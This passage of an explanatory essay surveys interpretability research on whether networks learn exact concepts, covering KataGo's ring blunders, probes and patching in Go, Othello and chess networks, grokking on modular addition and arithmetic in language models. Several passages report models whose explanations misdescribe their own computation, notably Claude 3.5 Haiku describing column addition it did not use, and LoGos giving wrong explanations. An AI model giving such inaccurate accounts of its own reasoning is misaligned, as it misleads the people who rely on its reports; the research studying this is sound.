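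Ma and colleagues then asked strong amateurs to judge 226 of LoGos's answers. They considered the move correct in 218 of them, and among those the explanation was correct in 121, ambiguous in 60 and wrong in 37. LoGos sometimes misused Go's technical terms, of which there are more than 600, and some of its remarks were too vague to be right or wrong. Its explanations are therefore an unreliable guide to how it picks moves.

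The skill was also narrower than a reader would infer from the scores. When Bai and colleagues gave LoGos one of their easy problems, it played elsewhere on the board and discussed the game as a whole, as it had been trained to do.

LoGos first received a game as a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. Ma and colleagues then added a 19×19 table showing where the stones were and retrained the model, and its accuracy stayed high beyond 200 moves. This suggests that the earlier model had trouble reconstructing the board rather than judging it. But ordinary code produced the table, so the result isn't evidence that the network can track a board itself. The same caution applies to KataGo's liberty marks, which code also produces.

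### What written steps add

A language model runs its network once for every word or part of a word it writes, and each run can use everything written so far. Long enough reasoning is therefore not limited by the fixed number of layers in a single run. The text can also serve as a list of the stones already visited, which Wu thinks KataGo's network lacks. More search doesn't give KataGo such a list, because search only looks further ahead in the game.

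Writing introduces a different weakness, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model checks a neighbouring point correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A ring of 16 stones takes 64 checks, and the model gets them all right about 94 percent of the time. The winding chain of 199 stones takes nearly 800 checks, and the success rate falls to about 45 percent. This model would follow the exact rule and still fail on most chains that long. But its errors would increase steadily with length and would not depend on whether the chain closes into a ring.

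A researcher also has to check that the model uses its written steps to reach the answer, because a model can describe the schoolbook method of addition while adding in another way. The researcher can, for example, delete a stone from the written list of visited stones and see whether the final count changes accordingly.

### The exact rule in a few lines

The best reply to the claim that networks learn only fragments is that a language model can write the general rule down. The standard method for counting liberties, called flood fill, takes only a few instructions:

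1. Mark the starting stone and put it on a list.
2. Take a stone off the list and look at each point next to it. If the point holds an unmarked stone of the same colour, mark that stone and add it to the list. If the point is empty, add it to the set of liberties, unless it is already there.
3. Repeat the second step until the list is empty, then count the set.

On the square ring of 16 stones, starting in the middle of one side, the marks spread in both directions.

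| Distance from the start | Stones checked so far | Liberties found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 13 | 24 |
| 7 | 15 | 26 |
| 8 | 16 | 28 |

The program reaches the stone opposite the start from both directions. It marks the stone the first time, so it doesn't add it to the list twice. It then checks that stone, finds the last two liberties and stops at 28, the right answer. Without the marks, it would keep circling the ring, like the counts in Wu's account of KataGo.

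A short proof shows that flood fill works on every chain. The program marks only stones that belong to the chain, because each new one touches a marked stone of the same colour. It also misses none. If it missed one, a path of stones would connect the start to the missed stone, and somewhere on that path an unmarked stone would follow a marked one. But the program checks every neighbour of a marked stone, so it would have marked that stone too. The program must stop, because each stone goes on the list only once. The proof covers rings of any size on any board, which no number of random tests could do.

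A language model can write this proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. The checker does not test whether the definitions are the intended ones, so somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem. If the model had defined diagonal stones as connected, the checker would accept the same proof for the wrong concept of a chain.

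### What a correct program or proof shows

Flood fill appears in many textbooks, so a model may have memorised it. New mathematics is better evidence, because the model has no existing solution to copy. In May 2026, as Zhang recounts, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians, rather than a proof checker, verified the argument. The conjecture concerns how the number of pairs grows as points are added, so no single arrangement could refute it. The model had to describe a construction for ever larger numbers of points and give an argument that covered all of them.

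This refutes the claim that networks can never produce an exact general rule, but it doesn't show that the network applies such a rule every time it runs. A model that finds a valid proof in only 1 percent of its attempts will find at least one in 300 independent attempts about 95 percent of the time. If a checker discards the failures, readers see only valid proofs, and the generality comes partly from the checker. To judge the network itself, readers need to know how many attempts it made and what the rejected ones looked like.

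Philosophers have argued for decades over where to draw the boundary in cases like this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding Chinese. One reply was that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with memory loss who keeps addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, consults it whenever he needs an address, and trusts what he has written there.

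Their conditions suggest a practical answer for liberties. The flood-fill program counts correctly on every board because it applies the definition of a liberty, but it does not determine when a count would help. A system that runs the program whenever it has to judge a chain, and acts on the result, has the exact concept if the program counts as part of the system. If a model writes the program when asked for code but only estimates liberties when it plays, its play does not use the exact concept expressed in its code.

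Testing the network on its own requires separate tests. A researcher could remove the marking step from the program and ask the model to predict, without running any code, which chains the altered program would fail on. The researcher could also change the rule so that diagonal stones connect, and see whether the model changes only the part of the program that looks up neighbours. Both tests would be difficult for a model that had only memorised the program.

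This reply works less well for life and death, because writing down the exact rule isn't enough to use it. A model can easily write a program that tries every sequence of attack and defence and would be right about every group, including rings. But on most real positions, the program would not finish in a reasonable time.

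## Probes and interventions inside the network

KataGo cannot state the rule it uses for chains, but anyone can download its weights, record every number the network computes as it evaluates a position, and search those numbers for representations of liberties and eyes. In a convolutional network, the numbers form channels, each of which holds one value for every point on the board. The version of KataGo that the ring attack first beat has 256 channels in each of its 40 blocks.

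### Reading a property with a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each channel's value by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The values h are the network's activity at one layer. Training the probe sets its weights w and constant b but leaves the network unchanged. Suppose a layer has three channels, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5 at an empty point. A probe for eyes has weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives the point an 82 percent chance of being an eye. The researcher then scores the probe on positions it did not train on.

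In 2021, McGrath and others used probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Their abstract, quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, reports when in training and where in the network each concept appeared. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, and corrected each score for guessing.

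Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed two Go networks, ELF OpenGo and a weaker one trained to imitate human moves. They used short programs to label positions for eyes, walls, cuts and ladder moves, then trained probes to predict these labels from each layer. A probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random case with the feature above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best layers, the average score was 0.98 for OpenGo and 0.96 for the other network. Ladders were the hardest of the four features to predict.

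### What a high score leaves open

A probe may learn to compute a property during its own training instead of reading it from the network. The layers of a Go network still contain much of the board position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the liberties from the stones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. For language networks, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe's ability to memorise.

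selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both get 97 percent on the real task, but the first gets 92 percent on the random labels and the second gets 70 percent. Their selectivities are 5 and 27 points, so the second probe's accuracy on the real task is much better evidence about the network.

Tomlin and colleagues used nearly 460,000 comments on human games to train probes that predict from a network's activity which Go terms a comment will contain. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 control words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.89 on OpenGo, higher than every Go term except "pincer". So a probe can score well on a word that names no Go concept, probably because commentators use the word in recognisable situations.

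Even if the network did compute the property, it may not use it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models to continue lists of moves. In ordinary games, the models trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. Linear probes on the last layer predicted where the pieces were. If the models relied on the board that the probe predicted, positions that the probe predicted badly should also lead to illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that always played the legal move that made the probe's board most inaccurate. For some models, this caused fewer illegal replies than letting the model choose the opponent's moves.

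When the models with the most training data did reply illegally to this opponent, the move was legal on the board decoded by the probe in only 2 to 19 percent of cases. In the rest, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board had no causal role in most of the models. But they probed only the last layer, so a model might still use the board in earlier layers and have an unused copy in the last one.

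### Rings as test cases

When a concept has rare exceptions, a probe's score depends heavily on the test positions. Wu thinks KataGo passes a count from stone to stone, and this count differs from the literal number of liberties only on chains with loops. If one test position in a thousand contains a large ring, scoring a probe against one quantity instead of the other changes its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A probe that is 99 percent accurate is wrong on ten times as many positions as contain such a ring, so its score cannot show which quantity the network computes.

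The labels can also hide the difference between a concept and an approximation to it. Tomlin and colleagues counted as an eye any connected empty area completely surrounded by stones of one colour. This definition ignores the diagonal corners, so it includes false eyes. A perfect score would not show that a network can tell real eyes from false ones, or that it handles the rings in which false eyes become real. Their ladder label was also local, marking a move that takes a chain from one liberty to exactly two, regardless of who wins the ladder.

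Researchers can fix this by scoring the probe on cases where the two quantities differ. For example, they could train a probe for liberties on ordinary chains, then apply it to rings and to the same rings cut at one point. The table shows what the probe should read for a ring of 24 stones with six liberties, if the cut leaves the liberties unchanged.

| Position | If the network computes literal liberties | If it passes counts along for 80 steps |
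|---|---|---|
| Ring cut at one point | 6 | 6 |
| Whole ring | 6 | About 40 |

The probe's training positions must not include rings. Some of KataGo's channels respond strongly when a ring closes, and a probe trained on correctly labeled rings could learn to use those channels to subtract the excess. It would then output six for both positions even if the rest of the network used a count of 40. A probe trained without rings may also fail just because the position is unfamiliar, so the test should include long, winding chains without loops, which are also rare. Since Wu expects networks to track how many moves a capture really takes, the test should use positions where that number equals the literal count. Nobody appears to have published such a test on KataGo.

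### Changing the activity

To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the output. The simplest intervention, ablation, sets part of the activity to zero or to its average. Activation patching instead copies in activity from another input:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, such as a ladder with and without a stone that lets the defender escape.
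2. Run the network on both and save the activity.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite the activity at one chosen place with the saved values from the second.
4. Let the later layers finish the computation, and record the output.
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

effect = (patched output − first output) / (second output − first output)

An effect of 0 means changing the chosen place makes no difference to the output, and an effect of 1 means changing it alone produces the second output.

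Many game programs receive earlier positions or moves as well as the current board, so changing one stone or piece can make the board inconsistent with that history. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using a version of Leela Chess Zero retrained to take only the current board. KataGo's input includes the last five moves, so patching experiments on it need to account for the same problem.

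### Ladders in Leela Zero

In 2023, Haoxing Du used patching to study how Leela Zero judges ladders. KataGo would have been a poor subject because its input contains the outcome of ladders. Du made 50 pairs of boards on which the attacker could continue a ladder. One board in each pair had an extra defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, which would let the chain escape. Leela Zero gave the continuing move a probability of about 40 percent without the breaker and 3.4 percent with it.

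A single channel, number 118, carried most of this difference. Copying its values in the first five layers from the board with a breaker to the board without one reproduced 79.9 percent of the difference in log probability, lowering the probability from about 40 to about 6 percent. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7 percent. The patch to channel 118 changed only 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the network's 40 layers output for each position. Information crosses at most two points of the board per layer, so the signal formed about as early as it could.

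This is strong evidence that the network uses the channel, but the channel doesn't represent the concept of a working ladder. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel seems to mark whether a stone stands in a useful place along a diagonal, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. Ladders in the other three directions appear to have similar channels.

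Du also had to limit the experiment to two starting lengths, because Leela Zero was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. Players rarely play ladders out, so long ones are uncommon in training. The rule for ladders is the same at every length, so this uneven accuracy means the network has only an approximation to it. The patching shows where much of the result is stored, but how the network calculates it is much less clear. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal, but together they reproduced only about 40 percent of its effect.

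### Layer 26 in KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of KataGo's ring blunders by comparing its activity on their pairs of boards with whole and broken rings. On the pair that differs by one stone, activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a hand-made pair and in a pair where the ring was safe, though the difference was fainter there. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the change was irrelevant.

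They then compared the network that the attack had beaten with a later version trained on ring positions. Given the same board with a ring, the two versions differed in the same channels of layer 26, so training on rings had changed the activity in much the same way as breaking the ring. The two networks were nearly alike up to about layer 11 and clearly different from about layer 21 onward. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause of the problem.

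The channels might hold KataGo's estimate of who is winning rather than anything about rings. That estimate changes sharply when the ring breaks, and training on rings changes it too. A channel that differs at every point of the board, and whose sign depends on whose turn it is, could hold the estimate. This would also explain the fainter difference for the safe ring, where KataGo correctly predicted that the group would live. The control pair cannot rule this out, because its change should not have affected the estimate. A better control would be a pair in which a group with no ring goes from safe to dead. If the same channels changed, they would probably reflect the estimate.

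Wang and colleagues compared activity but did not patch it, so it is also unknown whether these channels cause the blunder. Copying their activity from the broken ring to the whole one would test this. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have worked out the procedure any Go network uses to count liberties or eyes.

### The board inside an Othello network

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on random legal games of Othello. It receives only the list of moves, so it has to compute the positions of the discs itself. Kenneth Li and others reported in 2023 that linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, as summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Probes with an extra layer reduced the error rate to between 1.7 and 4.6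 percent in the deeper layers of the network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose above 99 percent from the end of layer four. The first linear probes had failed because their labels were "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum can combine two facts in this way, which is also why a perceptron fails on the three rows and two connecting stones. A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher's labels don't match how the network represents the property.

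*From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that a linear probe at layer 5 correctly identified the state of 99.4 percent of the squares in 58,000 new positions. If the errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares on a board right only 68 percent of the time. The average doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few kinds of position.

OthelloGPT uses this board. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the activity along the directions the probes had found, the network's behaviour changed too. In the chess models, by contrast, the board in the last layer seemed to have little influence. So researchers have to test, for each network and layer, whether the network uses the board that a probe can read.

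### Narrow rules in Othello

The 2024 online study *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found that many individual neurons follow narrow rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity. Many of the rules describe a particular line of discs that makes a move legal.

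To test whether the network uses these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two such lines for each square. They switched off the neurons for the first line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the second did. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the first group of positions and 8 percent of the second. So the neurons do what their rules suggest, but in most cases something else in the network kept the probability up. The researchers conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms. Some may be narrow rules that the trees cannot express, because a line with three enemy discs takes five conditions to describe.

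A collection of narrow rules can still be exact. A move in Othello is legal if a straight line runs from the empty square through one or more enemy discs to one of the player's own. An 8×8 board has 960 such lines, counting each combination of playable square, direction and length. A network with one correct rule for each line and an accurate representation of the board would identify every legal move, so it would have the exact concept for that board, though not for a larger one. Layer 5 alone has more than twice as many neurons as the rules require. Chains in Go can take far more shapes than any network has neurons, so a separate rule for each shape would leave gaps.

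### Features of a strong chess network

Probes and decision trees find only what a researcher thinks to ask about. Sparse autoencoders start from the activity itself and rewrite it as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which applies them to OthelloGPT, gives the quantity that training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

x is the original activity, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and h lists how active each feature is. The first term penalises errors in x̂, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, weighted by λ.

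A feature that matches a concept may have no influence on the output. The forum post *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* re-examined 30 features that had seemed to identify when a king is in check. About half of the network's features worked only at particular places in the written notation, so many of the 30 probably had no effect on the predictions the original study examined. Some of the others were narrow, such as one for check from a knight.

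In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used related methods on Leela Chess Zero, whose network plays at grandmaster level without any search. They selected some of the network's features, wrote a rule for what each one seemed to mark, and checked the rules against real positions. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

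| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares along a row that an enemy rook defends | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Simple features match their rules almost perfectly, while tactical ones match much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the low recall to features that draw finer distinctions than the rules do. The network may have many narrow detectors for one tactic, but sparse methods also tend to split a single concept into several features, so the table is weak evidence of how fragmented the network is.

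Their main example resembles the ring blunder. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked another capture higher. Removing White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7 percent. When they left the pawn on the board but suppressed the feature that marks it, the probability was 90.6 percent. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence.

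In another intervention, they copied the feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" to the square where the queen would land. The probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent, as it should if a rook defended that square. These results explain one misjudgment in far more detail than anyone has managed for rings. But they come from a single position and don't show how often the same features cause errors.

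The network can also look ahead without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a probe on part of Leela Chess Zero's activity could predict the best move two turns later with 92 percent accuracy. Interventions showed that the network's choice of move depended on this information in some positions. If the network looked ahead correctly in every position, it would have something close to a general procedure, but the study reports look-ahead only in some.

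### From use to exactness

Probes can show that a network contains information, and interventions can show that the network uses it. Both methods rarely show that a concept is exact, because they measure only what happens on chosen inputs. Du's result covers 50 pairs of boards with ladders of two lengths. A channel could have a large effect on all 50 pairs and still carry the wrong answer for a longer ladder.

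Interventions are more useful for testing a specific account of an error. In Wu's account, the counts travelling round a ring in opposite directions start to overlap when each has gone halfway. With two convolutions per block, that takes about 6 blocks for a ring of 24 stones and 15 for a ring of 60. So a probe's readings on whole and cut rings should start to differ in a later block when the ring is larger. If they started to differ in the same block regardless of ring size, the account would lose much of its support.

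The account also predicts the effect of patching. A researcher could overwrite the activity at one stone of a complete ring, in every block, with the values from the cut version. That should stop the counts from circulating around the ring and restore a correct verdict, even though the ring on the board is still complete. The same patch on an open chain should make little difference. Researchers could run both tests on eyes first, as Wu advises.

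## Recovering a network's whole algorithm

Probes and interventions examine parts of a network, on inputs that researchers choose. If researchers could write out the network's whole procedure, they could work out in advance which inputs it gets right. So far they have done this only for small networks with simple tasks, most often arithmetic.

### A late jump from memorising to generalising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, the task that Freeborn later used. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like Freeborn's network, it first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

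The general method began forming long before the jump. Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network added, they measured how well earlier versions performed with only that method and without it. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the general method, but its accuracy on untrained pairs stayed low. The jump came when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. A researcher who saw only the network's answers after 9,000 passes would have missed the general method, though it was already mostly built. With enough training pairs, performance on trained and untrained pairs improved together, without the delay.

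### 50 + 80 as a rotation

The network represents each number as a position on each of five circles, like an hour on a clock, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. On circle k, counting up by one moves the position k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.

On circle 14, the number 50 is 50 × 14 = 700 small steps from the start, which is six full turns of 113 steps plus 22. The number 80 is nine full turns plus 103. The leftover steps add up to 125, which is one more turn plus 12. The number 17 is also at step 12, because 17 × 14 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12. So 50 + 80 = 17 modulo 113.

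The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. It can combine two positions with a standard identity, where w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by adding a cosine from each circle:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Training sets the strengths αₖ, which are all positive. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. For 50 + 80 and the answer 17, a + b − c is 113, so all five angles are whole numbers of turns and all five cosines are 1. Since 113 is prime, no other answer from 0 to 112 gives a cosine of 1 on any of the circles. The right answer therefore gets the highest score for any positive strengths.

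The table shows the scores of four possible answers if all the strengths are 1.

| Circle | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Circle 14 on its own would barely separate 17 from 25, because eight more steps of 14 come to 112, just short of a full turn, so a tiny error could change the answer. With five circles, the next-highest scores are 2.6, for 33 and 1, which is 2.4 below the score for the right answer.

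The total depends only on a + b − c, so the same calculation applies to all 12,769 pairs, and the formula is exact for each of them.

### Whether the network is exact too

With the best-fitting strengths, this formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, and removing all the other frequencies made it slightly better. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average loss on untrained pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the network's output that the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

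Anyone can check whether the network is exact by running it on all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues describe the accuracy on untrained pairs only as near 100 percent, but their loss figure shows that the network made no mistakes on them. The loss on a pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network prefers a wrong answer, p is at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. One such mistake among the roughly 8,900 untrained pairs would raise the average loss to at least 0.00008, more than 300 times the reported figure. The network also got the training pairs right.

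The network answers every case in this domain correctly, using a method that follows from what addition modulo 113 means. It is probably the clearest example of a network with an exact concept. But the concept is narrow, because the step sizes on the circles are multiples of 1/113 of a turn, and the network would need retraining to add modulo 114.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers later disagreed about how such networks combine the two positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two designs on addition modulo 59, an ordinary transformer and one with its attention fixed to treat both numbers equally. They concluded that the first adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this method the Clock. The second seemed to use a different method, which they called the Pizza.

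The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the scores from circle k shrink by a factor of

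|cos(πk(a − b) / 59)|

which falls below 3 percent for the worst pairs. Noise can then easily change the answer. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of pairs right. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The Pizza formula accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75 percent. This suggested that a small change in design could cause a network to learn a different algorithm from the same data.

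*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) largely resolved the dispute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks published by Zhong and colleagues, then compared the two designs across hundreds of newly trained networks. In the first layer after attention, both designs arrange the pairs in nearly the same disc of midpoints. Neither has the clean circle of summed angles that the Clock requires at that stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that the pure Clock cannot arise under conditions that trained networks almost always meet.

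*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chinese remainder theorem to describe what all of these networks have in common. The theorem implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, and the networks use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, such as 9, 17 and 25 on circle 14, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

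By McCracken and colleagues' formula, six random circles are enough modulo 113 to give a 95 percent chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, the formula gives eight circles.

Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores still holds, but the network seems to compute those scores differently than they thought. An account can therefore predict 95 percent of the variation in a network's output and still be wrong about an intermediate step. The later studies cover only modular addition, so they don't show that networks converge on one method for other tasks.

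### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with many other skills. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with about 6 to 70 billion weights. They used activation patching to find which parts affect the answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the parts they found accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on problems it got right.

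Only about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, roughly 1.5 percent, had much effect. Many fire according to narrow rules, such as when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, or when the first number is even. Each makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they usually raise the right answer most. A program matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The matching was fairly lenient, requiring only a 60 percent overlap between the rule and the neuron's activity.

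To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer less total support. The model therefore made mistakes because its rules were too unreliable, not because it lacked rules for those problems.

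Pythia, another of the four models, seems never to have replaced its narrow rules with a general method, as the grokking networks did. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules developed gradually during training and were the main mechanism at every stage they tested. They note that their categories reflect patterns that people recognise. The models processed each number of up to three digits as a single symbol, so they couldn't easily add column by column, as people do.

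Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and a newer version of Llama. They found that the models represent numbers on what they call a helix, a combination of a straight line and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with values calculated from the helix, this restored 86 percent of the real activity's effect on the right answer's score. A polynomial with as many terms restored only 37 percent. Layers 14 to 18 appear to combine two helices into one for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

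Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices, and they think rotation may be one of several methods the models use. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 percent of the time, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. Rotation is exact in principle, but GPT-J still got nearly 2,000 sums wrong, while the 113 network made no mistakes on a larger domain.

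The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads a circle repeating every 10 could fire only for answers ending in 4, 5 or 6. That neuron would seem to follow a narrow rule if studied alone, even if many other neurons read the same circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement test is good evidence that the neurons share such circles, because it changes the input to all of them at once. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic features found in earlier work are only part of the mechanism, because some of the rules they found themselves have other forms.

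### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the detailed study behind this account, describes a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range with the right last digit.

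When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding without writing out steps. The explanation correctly describes a method that the model didn't use. A researcher who relied on it would expect the model to add longer numbers one column at a time.

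This is one example, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that found heuristics and others that found structured pathways for individual digits, and concludes that no unified account exists yet. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle sums written in symbols, in words and in code. If they don't, the model has separate procedures for what a person would do with one concept of addition.

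Nobody appears to have published a complete account of how any leading model of late 2026 adds two numbers. The older results are weak evidence about these models, which differ in size and training from the models studied earlier and often write out intermediate steps.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

When a network has too many possible inputs to test them all, a proof can sometimes establish how often the network is right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These transformers have only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could compare the proofs with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

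The networks' method is to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the four numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 3.4/6.4, or 53 percent, of the attention, and the network usually still outputs 50.

A compact proof uses an explanation like this to avoid testing every case. A program takes the network's weights and calculates a number b, and a mathematical argument shows that for any weights

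b ≤ true accuracy

For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, so the program has far fewer sequences to check. They assumed worst-case values for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

| Method | Calculations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
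| Test only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

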